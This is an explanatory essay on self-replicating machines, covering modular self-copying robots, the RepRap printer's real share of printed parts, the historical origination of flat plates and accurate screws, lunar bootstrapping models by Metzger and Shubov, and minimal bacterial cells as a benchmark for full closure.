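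*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes robots made from stacks of cubes. Each cube contains a motor, electromagnets and the complete copying program, and a diagonal cut lets its two halves swivel. To copy itself, a stack bends over and sets its top cube on the table, then picks up new cubes and piles them on that one. The stack can't reach over another of its own height, so the unfinished copy bends to help complete itself. A four-cube robot copied itself in two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. The cubes drew power from contacts in the table, and the experimenters supplied new cubes at fixed feeding stations.

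Hod Lipson, who led that laboratory at Cornell University, later moved to Columbia University and worked on robots that grow by absorbing other robots' parts. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) described a module called the Truss Link, a 280-gram bar with magnetic connectors at its ends. It can lengthen from 28 to 43 centimeters, but alone it can only crawl forward and backward. Six links joined to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, which combined and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope.

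This is growth rather than replication, though a finished robot could also help a flat arrangement of links fold into a tetrahedron. Under the team's rules, the robots could receive only energy and robot parts, with no physical help from other machinery, but an operator controlled the links in every physical experiment. The surroundings also helped. In simulation, the team had found that the folding was more likely to work if the robot crawled off a ledge and leaned against an obstacle.

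*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that Lipson's group used a new module to copy whole robots. Each module has two motor-driven joints, a battery, a small computer and magnets at both ends. An operator steered a three-module robot to three loose modules in turn, and it picked up each one magnetically. The new modules folded into the shape of the parent, and a programmed movement pulled the two robots apart. The team did the same with a five-module robot. The team copied each design only once, and nobody has tested whether the copies can reproduce.

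Unlike the 2005 cubes, the modules did not need a powered table or feeding stations. But a person had to find the parts and guide the robot to them, which the fixed positions in the 2005 setup had made unnecessary. It is hard to say whether this is an advance in self-replication, because help from an operator replaced help from the surroundings.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) want robots to build large structures from standard blocks and to build more robots when a job needs them. They have studied how a group of robots could decide when to add members and how big to make them, but in 2022 MIT News reported that a fully autonomous version was still years away. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) describes a robot called MILAbot, which moves like an inchworm and carries blocks on its side. Circuit boards on the robot's modules can melt solder to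 join the modules mechanically and electrically in one step, which should eventually let one MILAbot assemble another. The modules that move the robot use small ready-made motors.

### Subsystems and simple parts

Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University built self-replicating robots from parts that could not work on their own. His students first built remote-controlled LEGO robots that assembled copies of themselves. Jackrit Suthakorn, Andrew Cushing and Chirikjian then built one that needed no operator. It consisted of a controller, two treads and a gripper with sensors.

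The robot followed painted lines to each part in turn, gripped it and pushed it into place against the new controller. This took 135 seconds. The finished copy switched itself on 20 seconds later, followed the line to the starting point and began building another robot. According to Freitas and Merkle, Suthakorn reported that all the copies could do this, so the design passed the NASA team's Fertility Test. In more than 20 trials, the only problems were slight gripping errors when somebody had put a part in the wrong place. NASA's Phase A would have required copying a program into the new controller, but none of the listed steps did this.

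The group also tried to make the parts simpler. Lee and Chirikjian (2007) built a robot that assembled a copy of itself from six subsystems in less carefully prepared surroundings. Suthakorn and Chirikjian worked on a way for a robot to copy a control circuit by inspecting it, without a separate description. Von Neumann had considered and rejected this method.

Matt Moses, an engineer at the University of New Mexico, went further in 2002 with a machine made from sixteen kinds of snap-together parts that could, in principle, assemble a copy of itself from a supply of those parts. But Jones and colleagues report that it needed outside help to finish because its structure was not stiff enough. A machine made from simpler parts needs more joints, and each joint can bend or be assembled incorrectly.

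The British geneticist Lionel Penrose used no motors or electronics. He cut two kinds of block, A and B, from plywood or vulcanite, a hard rubber, and placed them in a channel where they could slide but not pass one another. When he shook the channel, loose blocks collided but did not join. But if he first put in a linked pair, its tilt made the blocks that hit it tilt and hook together in the same way. The new pairs had the same order as the first, either AB or BA.

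Penrose later built a more elaborate version in which each unit was a column of five blocks with hooks, levers and springs. A linked pair of columns picked up one loose column on each side, then split in the middle to make two pairs. Edward Moore built a copy of the simplest model and found that it worked reasonably well. These blocks are the simplest parts in any of the replicators, but a skilled designer had worked out their shapes so that shaking would assemble them.

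### A printer that makes some of its parts

RepRap differs from all of these because it makes parts but can't put them together. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, based the idea on the relationship between flowers and bees. The printer would make parts for another printer, people would assemble them, and in return the printer would make other useful things for its owners. He divided the work this way because machines can repeatedly make accurate parts but are bad at handling objects in ways that are easy for a small child, while people have the opposite strengths.

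The machine melts a plastic filament and builds objects in thin layers. This takes very little force, so the printer doesn't need the heavy cast base of a metal-cutting machine. The designers rejected methods that use lasers because a printer probably couldn't make a laser. They also rejected inkjet heads, partly because ink companies make money by selling expensive replacements.

A commercial printer made the plastic parts for the first model, Darwin. Darwin then printed the plastic parts for a second machine, which people assembled. On May 29, 2008, the second machine finished its first part, a belt tensioner that took about twenty minutes to print. Jones and colleagues judged the new printer as accurate as its parent. People can adjust each printer with screws after assembling it, so errors don't have to build up from one generation to the next, as they did in Kabamba's simulated arms.

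The claim that RepRap makes 48 percent of itself is based on the number of parts, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners are 73 percent of all the parts, and including them reduces the printed share to 13 percent. By weight, the printed share is probably about a tenth. The Darwin version of RepRap weighed 14 kilograms and needed 1,200 milliliters of printed parts, which would weigh about 1.5 kilograms if they were solid plastic.

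The designers noted that glue could replace the bolts, although this would make repairs harder. Using glue would raise the printed share to nearly 48 percent of all parts, even though the printer would make almost nothing new. A closure ratio based on part count can therefore rise greatly without the machine becoming any more self-sufficient.

The rest of Darwin cost about 500 euros. Builders bought motors, electronics, steel rods, drive belts, a power supply, and the heater, nozzle and temperature sensor for the print head. They also bought the plastic filament, though Jones and colleagues thought that somebody with a small crop of starchy plants could make one suitable plastic at home. The difficult step is drying the lactic acid it is made from until it contains less than one part of water in ten million. The team did this with heat and dry nitrogen, and the nitrogen would also have to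 be brought in from outside.

There were four RepRaps at the start of 2008 and about 2,500 machines based on the design by October 2009. That is more than nine doublings in under two years, but it doesn't show that the printers reproduced at this rate. Many of the machines were RepStraps, simpler printers that people built by other methods to make the parts for a RepRap, and two companies sold RepStraps with laser-cut frames. Nobody knew how many of the 2,500 contained parts printed by another RepRap. The estimate was based partly on sales of electronics kits, which the printers couldn't make.

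### Robots in robot factories

A robot factory can combine the two abilities by having some machines make parts and others assemble them. Factories with human staff have used robots to help build robots. The Japanese company Fanuc has long used its own robot arms to help make more arms, and a Japanese plant that the NASA team cited in 1980 was meant to use robots to make robots under human supervision. Gershenson and Čejková wrote in 2021 that factories where robots build other robots had never existed outside fiction, which is true only of factories that run without people.

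Makers of humanoid robots have announced similar plans. In February 2025 the American company Apptronik and the manufacturer Jabil announced that Apptronik's humanoids would work in the factories that produce them. Their first jobs were to include sorting parts, delivering them to the production line and putting together some subassemblies. In March another American company, Figure, presented a factory designed to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year and said that its humanoids would help build them.

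In these announcements, the companies described their intentions and planned capacity but did not report output, how many humanoids other humanoids had helped to build, or how often people had to step in. People would presumably still do the work outside the listed jobs, such as repairing the robots and final testing. To show progress toward self-replication, a company would have to publish the number of finished robots, the steps humanoids performed on each one, and the hours of human work that remained. Even a factory where humanoids did all the assembly would need chips and refined metals from elsewhere, so it would have the same basic limitation as the LEGO robot, on a much larger scale.

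### What nobody has demonstrated

Robots that assemble copies of themselves from a few supplied parts are well established. The LEGO robot did this without an operator more than twenty years ago, and its copies could do it too. But these robots don't make any of their parts, and RepRap, which does make parts, doesn't assemble them. No single machine has both made and assembled the parts for a whole robot, even from purchased metal stock, which was the goal of NASA's Phase C.

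None of these machines has made its own motors, sensors and chips from raw materials either. Existing industry makes all of these parts, but it uses millions of workers and a vast amount of equipment. In 2020, Ellery was working on ways to print electric motors from basic materials. Even with printed motors, the printer would still need control circuits and a source of refined metal.

### Impossibility, cost or lack of funding

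None of this evidence suggests that a self-sufficient machine is impossible. Von Neumann showed that self-replication is logically possible, and the working replicators show that physical assembly can continue past one generation. A 2003–2004 study for NASA also found no fundamental obstacle to a more ambitious design. According to Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible*, the investigators produced a preliminary plan for a useful replicator made of movable cells, and estimated that it would be less complex than a Pentium 4 chip. But this was only a design, and they expected full self-sufficiency to be extremely difficult. It is still unknown whether a small machine could achieve it, because nobody has completed the parts list for one.

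There is better evidence that lack of funding held the field back. Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, said in 1979 that the necessary technology already existed and that development might take about a decade. He left when the government changed in 1981, and Freitas and Merkle report that the new leadership decided not to fund the summer study's plan. Von Tiesenhausen asked for money to do more work on closure and apparently received none. Charles Rosen, a leading robotics researcher, asked the National Science Foundation to support self-replicating robots, without success. By 1983, Frosch knew of nobody working seriously on the subject.

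These refusals partly reflected doubts about difficulty and usefulness. The head of robotics at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory told a colleague that self-replication was too hard, would take too long and was unnecessary for the laboratory's missions. The work was also expensive. In 1956, Moore estimated that a machine able to copy itself from natural materials would cost $50 million to $70 million if everything went well, and hundreds of millions if it didn't. By comparison, NASA's whole 1980 summer study cost less than $1 million. More money might have produced better demonstrations, but we can't tell from the refusals whether it would have produced a closed system.

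Cost explains more of why these machines are still given parts, especially on Earth. RepRap had thousands of users and builders, many of whom could change the design, but they still bought their motors and electronics because these were cheap and widely available. Mendel, the model after Darwin, weighed half as much, cost 350 euros instead of 500 and could print larger objects. But it printed slightly less of itself, 46 percent of its parts instead of 48, not counting fasteners. The designers accepted this small loss in exchange for a better and cheaper machine, and they expected the share to rise once the printer could use several materials.

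Jones and colleagues defended this choice by comparing it to biology. Nearly all living things depend on other species, and very few microbes can survive on minerals alone, so the team saw little reason for a machine on Earth to make everything itself. The argument is much weaker for the Moon, where there is nowhere to buy a replacement motor. But a lunar replicator would have to be developed on Earth first, and until it worked, it would compete for money with machines that use purchased parts.

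## Starting with simpler tools and working upward

RepRap's builders bought whatever the printer couldn't make. An industry with no supplier nearby could instead put off the difficult parts. It would start with machines too crude to copy themselves, and each generation would make a better one until the full set existed. Toolmakers between 1750 and 1840 found ways to make tools more accurate than the ones they started with. Feynman cited them when his readers objected that the Autofac couldn't work because a tool can't make anything more accurate than itself. For example, a lathe with a crooked bed cuts crooked parts, so a lathe built from those parts should be worse. The toolmakers' solutions for flat surfaces and screws show how to avoid this problem.

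### Three rough plates make a flat one

A cutting tool that slides along a curved guide makes a curved cut, so accurate machines need flat surfaces. *Joseph Whitworth*, a page on the British industry reference site Grace's Guide, includes the English toolmaker's account of how he made them. He took two iron surfaces, as flat as a planing machine could make them, coated one thinly with coloring and rubbed the other over it. The color appeared in patches that marked the high spots. He scraped these down and repeated the process until the surfaces matched.

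Two matching plates may still be curved, because a dome fits a hollow of the same shape. Whitworth therefore used a third plate. Let a, b and c be the height by which the middle of each plate bulges above its edges, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit when their bulges add up to zero. If every pair fits, then

a + b = 0, a + c = 0, b + c = 0

The first two equations make b equal to c, and the third then makes both zero, so a is zero too. All three plates are flat, although nobody had a flat plate to start with.

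The London toolmaker Charles Holtzapffel describes the work in more detail in *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*. The worker fits plates A and B together by scraping both equally, fits C to A, and then tries C against B. If A still bulges by a thousandth of an inch, B and C are each hollow by a thousandth, so the gap between them is two thousandths. This doubling makes the error easier to see. The worker next corrects A and C together and checks them with B, then corrects B and C and checks them with A. Reaching a true surface takes several rounds.

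Three plates with the same slight twist would also fit one another in pairs. Rotating one a quarter turn would reveal the twist, and so would laying a straight-edge diagonally across a plate. Holtzapffel tells the worker to apply a straight-edge in all directions.

Whitworth learned his trade partly in Henry Maudslay's London workshop. The Linda Hall Library says Maudslay could make surfaces accurate to a thousandth of an inch. Whitworth's were a hundred times flatter. According to the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*, he took the idea of matching three plates from Maudslay.

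### A lathe cuts a better screw than its own

A screw-cutting lathe uses a long lead screw to move the tool along the spinning workpiece, so any error in the lead screw's thread shows up in the new screw.

Maudslay made his first screws by holding a knife at an angle against a turning cylinder of wood or metal. The slanting cut pulled the knife along, leaving a spiral groove, so he didn't need an existing screw to guide the knife. According to *On Originating Screws*, he made some hundreds of screws this way, and many of them agreed remarkably well.

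He then tried every way he could think of to keep a lead screw's errors out of the next screw, as Holtzapffel relates in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*. He turned the lead screw end for end and used different parts of it. He also linked two lead screws with a bar and mounted the tool at the middle of the bar, so that it moved by the average of the two screws' movements. If one screw is three thousandths of an inch ahead at some point and the other is one thousandth behind, the tool is only one thousandth ahead, but averaging can't remove an error that both screws share.

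After much work, Maudslay had a brass screw about seven feet long that was less than a sixteenth of an inch too long. He removed the error with a lever whose long arm was ten times the length of its short arm. The short arm moved the tool, and the long arm followed a straight bar beside the lathe. When he set the bar at a slight slant, the lever gradually pulled the tool back as it traveled. A slant of five-eighths of an inch over the whole length would make the new screw a sixteenth of an inch shorter. If he misplaced the end of the bar by a hundredth of an inch, the screw's length would be off by only a thousandth.

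The lever spread its correction evenly, so it couldn't fix local irregularities, which turned out to be common. Maudslay and his friend Barton each made a 15-inch screw, using different methods. The two screws matched along their whole length, and people considered them perfect. But two screws, like two plates, can match without being accurate. In 1810 the instrument maker Edward Troughton examined both screws with a pair of microscopes and found errors of every kind, including threads that were coarser in some places than in others and threads that ran at uneven angles.

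In the Encyclopædia Britannica article *Screw*, the physicist Henry Rowland later described how to remove local errors from a screw's thread. He used an 11-inch nut on a screw with about 12 inches of thread. A nut that long can fit tightly and still move freely only if the thread is the same everywhere. With emery and oil between them, and constant tightening, the nut grinds away irregularities. Rowland wrote that a good machine built around such a screw could mark a six-inch scale with no error greater than a hundred-thousandth of an inch.

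### What accuracy requires besides the tool

Whitworth's scraper could be inaccurate as long as it removed less metal than the error, in a place that some comparison had already identified. *Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys many techniques for measuring accurately without an outside standard. This approach works well for flatness and regularity. Length needs a standard because an inch is a convention, so Maudslay had to compare his screw with a standard measure. An industry far from Earth could choose its own inch, provided that nothing from Earth had to fit its machines.

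Better measurement also depends on better tools. Whitworth combined flat surfaces and a fine screw in a measuring machine that held a small test piece between two faces. According to a description reproduced by Research Press, turning a wheel by one of its 250 divisions moved a face by a millionth of an inch, which was enough to make the difference between the piece staying up and falling under its own weight.

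The work is slow and takes a lot of judgment. In Rowland's recipe, the worker turns the nut end for end every ten minutes for two weeks, with the screw in water kept constant to one degree Celsius. That is about 2,000 reversals if the grinding continues day and night. Holtzapffel's plate maker judges errors by the line of light under a straight-edge and by how much two surfaces rub. Toward the end, a careless worker can make the plates worse again.

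Holtzapffel found that copying a good plate was much easier than making three from scratch, and he recommended keeping the best one safe. A seed should therefore probably include a few reference plates and screws, since they add little weight. The machines would still need a way to check these references and renew them as they wear.

These methods address the objection about accuracy, but they depend on a supply of iron, emery and oil. A lunar industry that starts with simpler tools also has to widen its range of materials and eventually make its own electronics.

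### Seven sets of machines for the Moon

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models this for a lunar industry. The first machines on the Moon would be modern ones from Earth, but too few to copy themselves. They would use lunar soil to build a second generation, which would be worse than the first because its metal would be a poor mixture of whatever the soil contains. To be strong enough, these machines would have to weigh 2.5 times as much. The authors compare them to machines of the 1700s and want later generations to advance through technology equivalent to that of the 1800s and 1900s.

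| Generation | New materials | Electronics | Who runs the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Come from Earth inside the machines | People, mostly by remote control |
| 2.0 | None | Come from Earth as finished boxes | People, by remote control |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubbers, some chemicals | Crude local components, boxes from Earth | People, by remote control |
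| 3.0 | More chemicals, simple fabrics | 90 percent local, chips from Earth | People, with trials of autonomy |
| 4.0 | Layered and other advanced materials | 95 percent local, work begins on chip-making machines | Robots, under close supervision |
| 5.0 | Larger quantities | 99 percent local, including chips | Robots, under loose supervision |
| 6.0 | Everything the industry needs | 100 percent local | Robots, almost alone |

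The first set weighs 7.7 tons. It has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. If each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour and has power 70 percent of the time, the eight produce about 49 tons in two years, enough for two and a half sets at the heavier weight.

In the main cases, a new generation follows every two years. Running the machines as fast as possible requires 41 tons of deliveries from Earth and ends with about 40,000 tons of equipment and as many as 100,000 humanoid robots. Running them at half speed requires only 12 tons over about 20 years and ends with 156 tons and 60 robots. Both cases start with the same set of machines, but the faster industry needs more from Earth because it builds more machines before it can make their electronics. If imports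 are expensive, it is better to keep the industry small until it can make all its own parts, and expand it afterwards.

In the slower case, the industry levels off near 100 tons before it reaches closure. Metzger and colleagues see this as agreeing with the mass of NASA's lunar seed. The agreement only weakly supports either number, because the NASA team chose its figure beforehand and the plateau depends on the speed and equipment weights assumed in the model.

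### What the lunar model assumes

Human operators on Earth would do much of the early work by remote control. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so it is awkward to tighten a screw while watching a screen. Metzger and colleagues propose that the operator work in a virtual copy of the site. The robot on the Moon would imitate the operator's movements, and software would regularly correct any mismatch between the virtual copy and the real site.

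A remotely controlled robot that works 70 percent of the time needs about three full-time operators, so 60 robots would occupy around 180 people and 100,000 would occupy 300,000. The plan therefore relies on robots that, by the fourth generation, can improve at a task through simple positive and negative feedback. The authors expected such robots by 2030, based on the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecasts.

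The results are also sensitive to printing speed. Commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, a fifth to a third of the assumed rate. At that speed, one generation might need ten years to produce the next, during which machines would break down and operators' wages would add up. The paper suggests printing molds and casting most parts in aluminum or iron.

Later machines have come closer. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* lists a 97-kilogram metal printer that makes 16 cubic centimeters an hour, or about 0.125 kilograms of steel. At that rate, it would need roughly 780 hours to print its own weight, compared with 600 for the larger printer in the lunar model. But it uses refined material from Earth, while the lunar printers would have to use metal from a crude refinery.

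Sunlight matters even more. If the machines had power 40 percent of the time instead of 70, the industry would end up less than a tenth as large.

Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough and say it is meant mainly to organize thinking. It leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the operators. It treats later generations as scaled versions of the first, though it sets aside 80 tons for construction equipment and 10 tons of metal for dust-free laboratories. They chose the percentages of local electronics as targets, and the model assumes that each generation meets its target without showing that it would. The weakest step is the move to local chips. Ellery estimates that a modern chip plant needs around 30 separate processes, which makes this step look much harder than a change from 95 to 99 percent. Metzger and colleagues suggest that the first lunar chips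 could be much cruder, and that growth could slow down if the targets prove too ambitious.

### Why deliveries of chips run into trouble

The plan includes chip-making because imports grow with the industry. When the plan was written, launching a kilogram into low Earth orbit cost about $10,000, and landing one kilogram near a lunar pole meant launching about four. Each kilogram landed would therefore cost about $40,000, not counting the cost of the trip from orbit to the Moon.

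At the paper's rate for later growth, the 40,000-ton industry would triple every year. If each ton of equipment contains a kilogram of chips, the next year's growth would require 80 tons of chips and $3.2 billion in launches. Five years later, the yearly requirement would be about 19,000 tons of chips and nearly $780 billion in launches.

Cheaper rockets don't help for long. By 2020, launching cargo to low orbit on Falcon Heavy, a large American rocket, cost about $1,400 a kilogram, slightly less than the authors had hoped. This cuts the launch bill to a seventh, but an industry that triples every year grows sevenfold in less than two years, which cancels the saving.

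The argument is strongest if a government on Earth pays for everything out of a fixed budget. At the old price, launching the chips adds about $40 to the cost of each kilogram of new equipment, which an industry with valuable enough exports might afford. The industry would still depend on how many chips people on Earth could make and launch, and on finding enough buyers.

### A factory that keeps its operators

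Mikhail Shubov proposed a guided self-replicating factory that would rely on people and imports at the start. People at tens of thousands of computers on Earth would run a factory on the Moon, and astronauts would run one on Mercury, Mars or an asteroid. The factory would make metal, plastic, simple parts and rocket fuel, and import turbines and other complicated machinery from Earth.

Shubov thinks that making solar cells may be too complicated for a lunar base, because it involves layers less than a thousandth of a millimeter thick. He would ship the cells from Earth and cover them with lunar glass. Metzger and colleagues, by contrast, include a 188-kilogram solar-cell factory in their first set. If Shubov is right, the lunar industry would have to import its power supply as well as its chips.

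His factory would grow slowly for about ten years while people set it up, and then exponentially. After 10 to 12 doublings, it would weigh several million tons, make almost all its own machinery, and have tens of thousands of astronauts. If "several million" means three to five million, that implies it would weigh about 700 to 5,000 tons when exponential growth began. He expects the total cost to be $500 billion or more.

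Keeping human operators makes the robots much easier to design, but Shubov expects that the number of astronauts will have to nearly double each time the factory doubles. Deliveries from Earth might even rise during the first years of exponential growth.

Shubov considers a fully automatic factory beyond the technology of 2021 and possibly centuries away. This is a judgment about unknown difficulties and isn't based on a calculation. If automation arrives late, his factory would keep growing as long as it could get people and machinery, while the lunar industry of Metzger and colleagues would have to pause or hire many more operators.

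### What a lighter seed costs

Halving the weight of the starting seed adds only one doubling time, provided that the lighter seed can still grow. Twelve tons become 100 after about three doublings. If weight were the only issue, designers should therefore choose a very small seed.

But a small seed has to build machines that a complete factory would already have. The lunar model shows one version of this trade-off, between delivered mass and time. If the humanoid robots take three times as long to assemble each machine, the industry needs more robots early on, and deliveries from Earth rise from 41 tons to about 83. Planners could instead keep deliveries at 41 tons or less and let the project take another six to eight years.

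Each extra stage also adds a chance of failure. The lunar plan has six steps from one set of machines to the next. If each step had a 90 percent chance of succeeding and nobody could repair a failure, the whole sequence would succeed only 53 percent of the time. Deliveries from Earth improve these odds because engineers can send a replacement part or change the plan. An industry without outside help would need spare equipment, which would make its seed heavier again.

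Somebody must also design all the intermediate machines. A factory that starts out complete needs one set of instructions for copying itself, while one that grows in stages needs instructions for building each stage and for moving to the next. Old engineering books would help, but they describe machines for places with air, running water and coal. Nobody has built a foundry that uses crude lunar alloys and is staffed by robots.

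### How much of the historical delay was discovery

Metzger and colleagues want to compress three centuries of industrial development into a few decades. They argue that most of the technology already exists and that the parts that are hardest to make can come from Earth during the early stages.

The screw-cutting lathe gives their argument some support. *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* includes a drawing of one from 1483, with the tool-guiding slides often credited to Maudslay. According to Today in Science History, Maudslay's great contribution, around three centuries later, was to combine such a slide with interchangeable gears and a power-driven lead screw. Construction time accounts for little of that gap, since Rowland's screw took two weeks to grind once somebody knew how.

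Discovery explains only part of the delay. Earlier toolmakers may also have lacked cheap power, good metal or customers who needed accurate screws. Ideas also took time to spread. An 1887 obituary of Whitworth, reprinted by Grace's Guide, says that others had already proposed all his notable products and credits him with getting people to adopt them. A planned industry could skip the persuasion and might not need customers, but it would still need power and metal.

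A robotic lunar industry would also have to make some discoveries of its own. Maudslay and Barton thought their screws were finished until Troughton found faults in them under a microscope, and robots working with lunar dust and unfamiliar alloys would probably run into hidden faults too. Countries that industrialized late are a better guide to the speed of growth than Maudslay's time, because they could copy methods that already worked. But they could also buy machines from countries that had industrialized earlier, so their speed is less informative about an industry that has to build every machine itself.

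## Living cells and molecular machines

In the slower scenario described by Metzger and colleagues, a lunar industry weighs 156 tons by the time it can make everything it needs. Some bacteria that live on sunlight and seawater weigh less than a trillionth of a gram. They refine their own materials, make their own parts, capture their own energy and carry their own instructions, so full closure is possible at a microscopic size.

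### The cell as von Neumann's machine

A bacterium has counterparts to the main pieces of von Neumann's constructor. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* identifies the description with DNA and the copier with the proteins that duplicate it. Construction takes two steps. The enzyme RNA polymerase copies a gene from the DNA into RNA, a similar chain molecule. A ribosome then reads the RNA and joins amino acids into the protein that the gene specifies.

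A ribosome can't make another ribosome by itself, so it isn't a universal constructor on its own. Its core consists of RNA, and ribosomes make only proteins. RNA polymerase makes the RNA, but it is a protein and has to come from a ribosome. Each needs the other, like the chips and the chip plant in the worked example, so a dividing cell has to pass on both.

This raises the question of where the first constructor came from. An ancient rabbinic text lists the first pair of tongs among the things God made just before the Sabbath, because a smith needs tongs to make tongs. The biologist Robert Rosen made a similar objection to von Neumann's theory. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* argues in response that random mutations can turn a crude constructor into a slightly better one, much as Maudslay's lathes produced better lead screws. This explains how a constructor could improve,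 but it assumes that a crude one already existed.

### The smallest parts list

Biologists have come closer to a full parts list for a replicator than the lunar planners did, because each gene specifies a protein or a working piece of RNA. In 1995 they could compare the complete genes of two bacteria for the first time. One had 1,815 genes, the other had 525, and they shared 256. The shared count is far too low as an estimate of the minimum a cell needs, because two bacteria may use different genes for the same essential job. A single cell may also have two genes that can do the same essential job, so that it survives the loss of either one but dies without both.

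In 2016, Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues reported in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* that they had removed as many genes as they could from a bacterium that started with 901. Their first design, based on published biology and data about which single genes the cell could lose, kept 471 genes. When they tested the design in eight sections, only one section gave living cells, and those grew poorly. After three more rounds they had a living cell, called JCVI-syn3.0, with 473 genes, a different selection from those in the failed design.

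The team could assign most of these genes to a broad job, and the jobs fit von Neumann's scheme quite well:

| Job | Genes | Counterpart in von Neumann's design |
|---|---|---|
| Reading genes and making proteins | 195 | Constructor, with some control |
| Copying and preserving DNA | 34 | Copier |
| Membrane, including transport through it | 84 | None, since his parts were freely available |
| Processing food and small molecules | 81 | None, for the same reason |
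| Unknown | 79 | Unknown |

About a third of JCVI-syn3.0's genes deal with supplies, a large share for a cell that has to make few of its own materials. The laboratory medium provides nearly all the amino acids, fats, DNA building blocks and vitamins it needs. In the NASA team's terms, the cell is at about Phase C, because it makes its own machinery but from refined materials.

In 2016 the team didn't know exactly what 149 of the genes did. A decade later, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* reported that the function of about 15 percent was still unknown, with only computer predictions for a quarter of those.

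The genome was also not a complete seed, because Hutchison and colleagues had to put it into an existing living cell, whose ribosomes and other machinery first read it. Other researchers are trying to assemble a cell from separate components, but *Challenges in observing transcription–translation for bottom-up synthetic biology* describes a living artificial cell as an unmet challenge. Shirt-Ediss (2016) argues in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* that a cell's membrane, chemistry and instructions work only because they are closely coupled, so a membrane, a metabolism and a genome developed separately would probably not function when combined. If machines are similar, a factory whose sectors all pass their own tests could still fail as a whole.

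### How the surroundings change the number of genes

Hutchison and colleagues note that a minimal genome is minimal only for a particular environment. The range is wide:

| Organism | What the surroundings provide | Genes |
|---|---|---|
| Some bacteria that live inside other organisms | A host's own chemistry | Fewer than 200 for proteins |
| JCVI-syn3.0 | A rich laboratory medium | 473 |
| *Mycoplasma genitalium* | An animal host | 525 |
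| *Pelagibacter ubique* | Seawater with some organic matter | About 1,350 |
| *Prochlorococcus* | Sunlight and the minerals and gases in seawater | About 1,700 |
| *Escherichia coli* | Many different environments | 4,000 to 5,000 |

The two ocean bacteria are among the smallest of their kinds. Stephen Giovannoni and colleagues published the gene count for *Pelagibacter* in 2005, and Gabrielle Rocap and colleagues published the one for *Prochlorococcus* in 2003. Living on light and inorganic matter seems to take around 1,200 more genes than living in a rich medium. This is only a rough estimate of what closure requires, because nobody has trimmed *Prochlorococcus* to its minimum, and some of its genes help it cope with changing conditions at sea. *Prochlorococcus* also isn't entirely independent, because it lacks an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide and grows better when neighboring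 microbes remove the chemical from the water.

The bacteria with the fewest genes descend from more complex ones. According to *Integrative characterization of the near‐minimal bacterium Mesoplasma florum*, the ancestors of mycoplasmas and their relatives lost a large number of genes, leaving many of their chemical pathways incomplete. In the laboratory, researchers have removed large parts of the *E. coli* genome, mostly without slowing its growth in rich media. But these strains often grow more slowly in a medium with only basic nutrients, according to *Adaptive laboratory evolution of a genome-reduced Escherichia coli*. Similarly, a machine shop that gets rid of its foundry can work as before only while castings are delivered.

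### Evolution and simulation of the minimal cell

Removing genes lengthened the cell's doubling time from about one hour in the original bacterium to about three in JCVI-syn3.0. The smaller cell also grew into irregular filaments, but *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that a different design for one of the genome's eight sections restored a regular shape. The later versions have about 20 more genes than JCVI-syn3.0.

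Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a minimal cell*, let one of these versions evolve. At first, its fitness in direct competition was 53 percent lower than the untrimmed bacterium's. After 2,000 generations, or 300 days, it had reached the untrimmed bacterium's original fitness. The cells improved by mutation and selection, without anyone redesigning them.

This would be hard for an industry to imitate. The measured mutation rate was about 3 per 100 million DNA letters per generation, the highest in any known cell. For a genome of 531,000 letters, that is one new mutation in roughly every 60 copies. The populations contained more than ten million cells, so each letter mutated hundreds of times somewhere during the experiment. Selection could discard huge numbers of bad copies because each weighed almost nothing, but nobody could afford to build ten million lunar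 factories to find a few good variations. The cells also grew in a rich medium, so the experiment doesn't show that they could evolve to need fewer supplies.

In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) have since simulated the cell's whole life cycle, about 100 minutes in which it reads its genes, processes food, copies its DNA, grows and divides. Chance events made each simulated cell a little different. The University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports that the length of the simulated cycle was, on average, within two minutes of the real cell's.

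The agreement is impressive, but the team had used experiments to refine the model, so it wasn't a blind prediction. The model also averages the behavior of molecules instead of following every atom. Still, nobody has a comparable model of an industrial replicator, and it would be very useful to have one before sending a seed to the Moon.

### Why small replicators can be fast

Small objects have more surface for their mass, so they can take in materials faster, as Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar point out in *The industrial explosion*. The minimal cell, about 0.3 micrometers wide, has over three million times as much surface per unit of volume as a one-meter sphere.

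Transport is easier in a bacterium too. Von Neumann put a lot of effort into moving things around his machine, but a bacterium's molecules drift to where they react. The time this takes grows with the square of the distance, so molecules would need a hundred times as long to drift across a cell ten times as wide.

Bacteria also save time by starting on the next generation early. *E. coli* takes about 40 minutes to copy its DNA, yet in nutrient-rich conditions it can divide every 20 minutes, because a new round of copying begins before the last one ends. A newborn cell therefore already has partly copied DNA for its own offspring. A factory could similarly put each new machine to work before the rest of the new factory was ready.

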